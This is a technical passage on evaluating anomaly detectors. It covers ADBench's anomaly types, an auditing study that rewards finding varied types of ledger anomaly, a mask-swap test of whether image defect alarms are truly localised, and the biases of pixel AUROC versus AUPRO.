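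A dependency anomaly might combine a tall person's height with a small child's weight. LOF ranked second on this type but did poorly on clustered anomalies. Röchner and colleagues point out that users can act on these results but can do little with ADBench's overall comparison.

On local anomalies, even XGBOD, which adds unsupervised detectors' scores to a supervised model, did worse than LOF when half of the training anomalies were labeled. Han and colleagues suggest that local anomalies differ too much from one another for the labeled ones to represent the rest. On clustered anomalies, which resemble each other, the methods that used labels beat the best unsupervised detector.

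The way ADBench generates anomalies limits what its detector ranks mean. Multiplying the cluster centres by five moves each cluster by four times its distance from zero, so the difficulty depends on where a feature's zero lies. It also pushes the clusters further apart without making them narrower. If there is more than one cluster, the anomalies have a larger overall variance than the normal items and would count as scattered under Emmott and colleagues' measure. ADBench's clustered anomalies therefore do not directly test masking by a tight group. Han and colleagues also did not test each anomaly type at different anomaly ratios, and they list mixtures of types and different ratios as possible extensions.

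### Newer results by type

*A Theory of the Mechanics of Information* (2025) tested detectors on such mixtures. It used ADBench's recipes to generate equal numbers of each of the four anomaly types in every data set. CBLOF, which scores items by their distance from clusters, had been the best unsupervised detector on ADBench's original data. On the mixtures, its AUROC was 0.585 and its average precision was 0.136, compared with 0.906 and 0.327 for the paper's own detector.

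The paper concludes that mixtures are harder, but one AUROC for a mixture can't show which types of anomaly a detector fails on. Once a detector is fitted, its AUROC on a mixture of four equally common types is the mean of its AUROCs on the individual types. A figure of 0.585 could come from four mediocre results or from 0.95, 0.95, 0.40 and 0.04. Reporting the four separately requires no further experiment.

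*Anomaly Detection via Mean Shift Density Enhancement* (2026) draws a broader rule from ADBench, that neighbour and density methods suit local anomalies while projection and variance methods suit clustered ones. *Vendi Anomaly Scores for Efficient and Accurate Anomaly Detection* (2026) tests anomaly types on features extracted from images and text. Its local anomalies belong to a different class but look plausible among the members of a normal class, like a dog with cat-like fur. They were substantially harder for every method to detect than the other types. They differ from ADBench's local anomalies, so LOF's success on ADBench may not carry over.

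The accounting study by Gronewald and colleagues is the clearest example of how one type of anomaly can take nearly all the places at the top of a detector's ranking. The largest ledger had 279,975 entries, of which they had altered 1.5% in five ways. Principal component analysis and two kinds of autoencoder each placed an average of 98 anomalies among the 100 highest-scoring entries, but at least 95.8 of those 98 were of one type, entries posted to an account that nobody had used before. A nearest-neighbour detector found only 34, but they were of more than one type.

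Much of this is explained by how the data represented accounts. Each new account got its own column, which made its entry look extremely unusual. A new contra account (the account on the other side of the entry) got no column of its own, and no detector found more than 15% of those entries on any of the four ledgers.

To reward variety, Gronewald and colleagues divide the review list equally among the types. If a type has fewer anomalies than its share, the unused places go to the other types. Each type's score is its number of hits divided by its share, capped at 1, and the final score is the average over types. With 100 places and types of 10, 30, 200 and 400 anomalies, the shares are 10, 30, 30 and 30. A list with 100 anomalies of the largest type scores only 0.25. On the largest ledger, the three detectors with 98 hits scored at most 0.226, and the nearest-neighbour detector scored at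 least 0.284. These scores come from hits averaged over five runs. The order depends on how much weight each type gets, and it held for 63% of the random weightings that Gronewald and colleagues tried.

They also record how far down the ranking an auditor must read to reach the first anomaly of each type. On a public synthetic ledger with 102,429 entries, 0.83% of them anomalies, the nearest-neighbour detector found the most anomalies in its top 1,000 entries. But it ranked its first wrongly matched payment, one of the eight anomaly types, at 4,641, whereas ECOD had found at least one anomaly of every type by rank 1,103. For ECOD and four other detectors, legitimate entries on rarely used accounts, such as rent and wages, crowded out anomalies by filling between 96 and 99 of the top 100 places.

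When a detector learned from auditors' verdicts on the entries it had ranked highest, it found more anomalies but few additional types. The number of anomalies found in 100 reviews rose from 40 to 68, while the average number of types rose only from 2.7 to 3.0. A bank that labels only its highest-scoring payments could likewise get better at finding only the types of fraud it already finds.

### Comparing alarms with the wrong defect mask

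A detector that flags a photograph should also locate the defect. The usual test is whether its highest-scoring location overlaps the defect mask, the outline a person drew around the defect. But if defects often appear in the same part of the picture, a detector that always scores that part highest will pass.

Deng controls for this by comparing each alarm with masks from other images as well. The test computes

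lift = share of defects with an alarm that overlaps the right mask − the same share with masks from other images

Swapping the masks between images keeps the detector's alarms and the usual sizes and positions of defects the same, but each image is no longer paired with the mask of its own defect.

Deng applied three detectors to 120 images of small production defects, photographed with three optical set-ups called LSM-2, LSM-1 and ASM. Repeating this with three different splits of the normal images gave 1,080 evaluations. The thresholds were meant to keep the false-positive rate below 10%. Of the 378 alarms, 230 (61%) overlapped the correct mask. The first nine rows of the table show these results, and the last two come from a separate set of magnetic-tile photographs. Percentages in the table are shares of the defect images, averaged over the three splits.

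| Detector and images | AUROC | Recall | Overlaps right mask | Overlaps other masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore, LSM-2 | 0.893 | 26.3% | 23.2% | 22.5% |
| PatchCore, LSM-1 | 0.752 | 13.0% | 10.9% | 9.7% |
| PatchCore, ASM | 0.860 | 35.0% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| DINOv2, LSM-2 | 0.974 | 70.7% | 68.7% | 68.0% |
| DINOv2, LSM-1 | 0.927 | 56.5% | 32.6% | 30.3% |
| DINOv2, ASM | 0.942 | 70.7% | 38.2% | 12.3% |
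| PaDiM, LSM-2 | 0.923 | 31.3% | 16.2% | 16.0% |
| PaDiM, LSM-1 | 0.633 | 10.1% | 9.4% | 9.4% |
| PaDiM, ASM | 0.802 | 8.9% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Wide ResNet-50, magnetic tiles | 0.743 | 37.2% | 26.0% | 5.8% |
| ViT-B/16, magnetic tiles | 0.771 | 36.5% | 30.1% | 6.9% |

Of the nine combinations, only DINOv2 on the ASM images clearly exceeded chance, with a lift of 25.9 percentage points (95% interval 15.9 to 34.7). When Deng pooled the three set-ups for each detector, there was also good evidence of a small effect for PatchCore, but not for PaDiM.

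DINOv2 on the LSM-2 images had the best AUROC in the table (0.974). It is the detector from the previous section whose recall ranged from 45.5% to 87.9%. Its alarms overlapped the right mask 97% of the time, but they overlapped masks from other images almost as often. The lift was only 0.7 points, so the high overlap is little evidence of good localisation.

That does not prove that the detector ignored the defects. If every defect lies in the same place, even a perfect detector has a lift of zero, and Deng acknowledges that the test has little power when defects share their position and appearance. The high overlap with other masks suggests that most LSM-2 defects lie in about the same place. One check is to see where the detector's scores peak in normal photographs. If they usually peak where the defects lie in other photographs, the detector is probably reacting to the position. Another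 check is to crop the images differently so that the defects move.

The magnetic tiles gave a clearer result. Deng fixed the procedure before looking at the results and used 388 defects with usable masks. The two detectors' lifts were about 20 and 23 points, with intervals well above zero. Defects of one kind might tend to occur in one place, so Deng also compared each alarm only with masks of the same kind of defect. The lifts were still 18.5 and 21 points. These detectors ranked images much worse than DINOv2 did on LSM-2, but the evidence that their alarms pointed to the defects is far stronger.

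On the production images, larger defects were also more likely to cause an alarm. Size had an even stronger effect on whether the alarm overlapped the mask, partly because a larger mask is easier to hit by accident. Comparing raw overlap for large and small defects therefore exaggerates how much better a detector locates the large ones.

### How region-based scores treat small and large defects

Many image benchmarks score every pixel instead of one location. Suppose a test set has one defect of 10,000 pixels and nine of 100 pixels each. A detector that finds only the large one has a pixel recall of 92%, although it misses nine of the ten defects. Pixel AUROC has the same bias because it weights each defect by its area.

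Per-region overlap gives every defect the same weight. *Explainable Deep Convolutional Multi-Type Anomaly Detection* (2025) defines it, for a given threshold, as

PRO = the average, over all marked regions, of flagged pixels in the region / all pixels in the region

The detector that finds only the large defect has a PRO of 10%, and one that finds only the nine small ones has a PRO of 90%. The usual summary, AUPRO, averages PRO over false-positive rates from 0% to 30%. *A Structured Benchmark for Text-Guided Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses AUPRO as its main localisation score because pixel AUROC can stay high when the anomaly map is imprecise. With a pixel AUROC of 0.98, on average about 2% of normal pixels score higher than a defective one. In a 256 by 256 image, that is about 1,300 pixels, more than many defects cover.

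The two scores can differ widely for the same detector. In *A Multi-Source Ultrasound Benchmark Revealing the Limits of Contemporary Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2026), PatchCore had a pixel AUROC of 0.76 but an AUPRO of 0.40 on one set of scans. Random anomaly scores give an AUROC of 0.5 but an AUPRO of only 0.15 with the usual 30% limit on the false-positive rate. If the benchmark used that limit, two other detectors with an AUPRO of 0.17 located anomalies barely better than chance, although their AUROCs were 0.59 and 0.66.

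Equal weights distort PRO when the masks are noisy. Bertoldo, Ameln and colleagues (2024) found in *AUPIMO* that many masks in VisA contain meaningless specks, some only one pixel in size. PRO counts each speck as much as a real defect. If the ten defects in the example came with ten specks, a detector that outlined every real defect and no specks would have a PRO of 50%, but a pixel recall of about 99.9%.

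The 30% limit is also very loose. In an image of 256 by 256 pixels, it allows nearly 20,000 false pixels, while most defects in MVTec AD cover between about 65 and 6,500. Bertoldo and colleagues propose a stricter score that measures false positives only on normal images and limits them to rates between 0.001% and 0.01%, or at most about seven pixels per image. It computes recall separately for each defective image, so specks have little influence and failures on individual images remain visible. On MVTec AD's photographs of zippers, several detectors scored 100% on their best image and 0% on their worst. But a small defect still counts for little when it shares an image with a large one.

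A factory that cares about small defects can report recall separately for each range of defect sizes, so it doesn't have to choose one weighting for all sizes. It can remove specks below a stated size, sort the remaining defects into bands, such as under 0.1%, 0.1% to 1% and over 1% of the image, and measure recall for each band at the same false-positive rate on normal images. These bands can also be the rows of the ratio-by-pattern grid.
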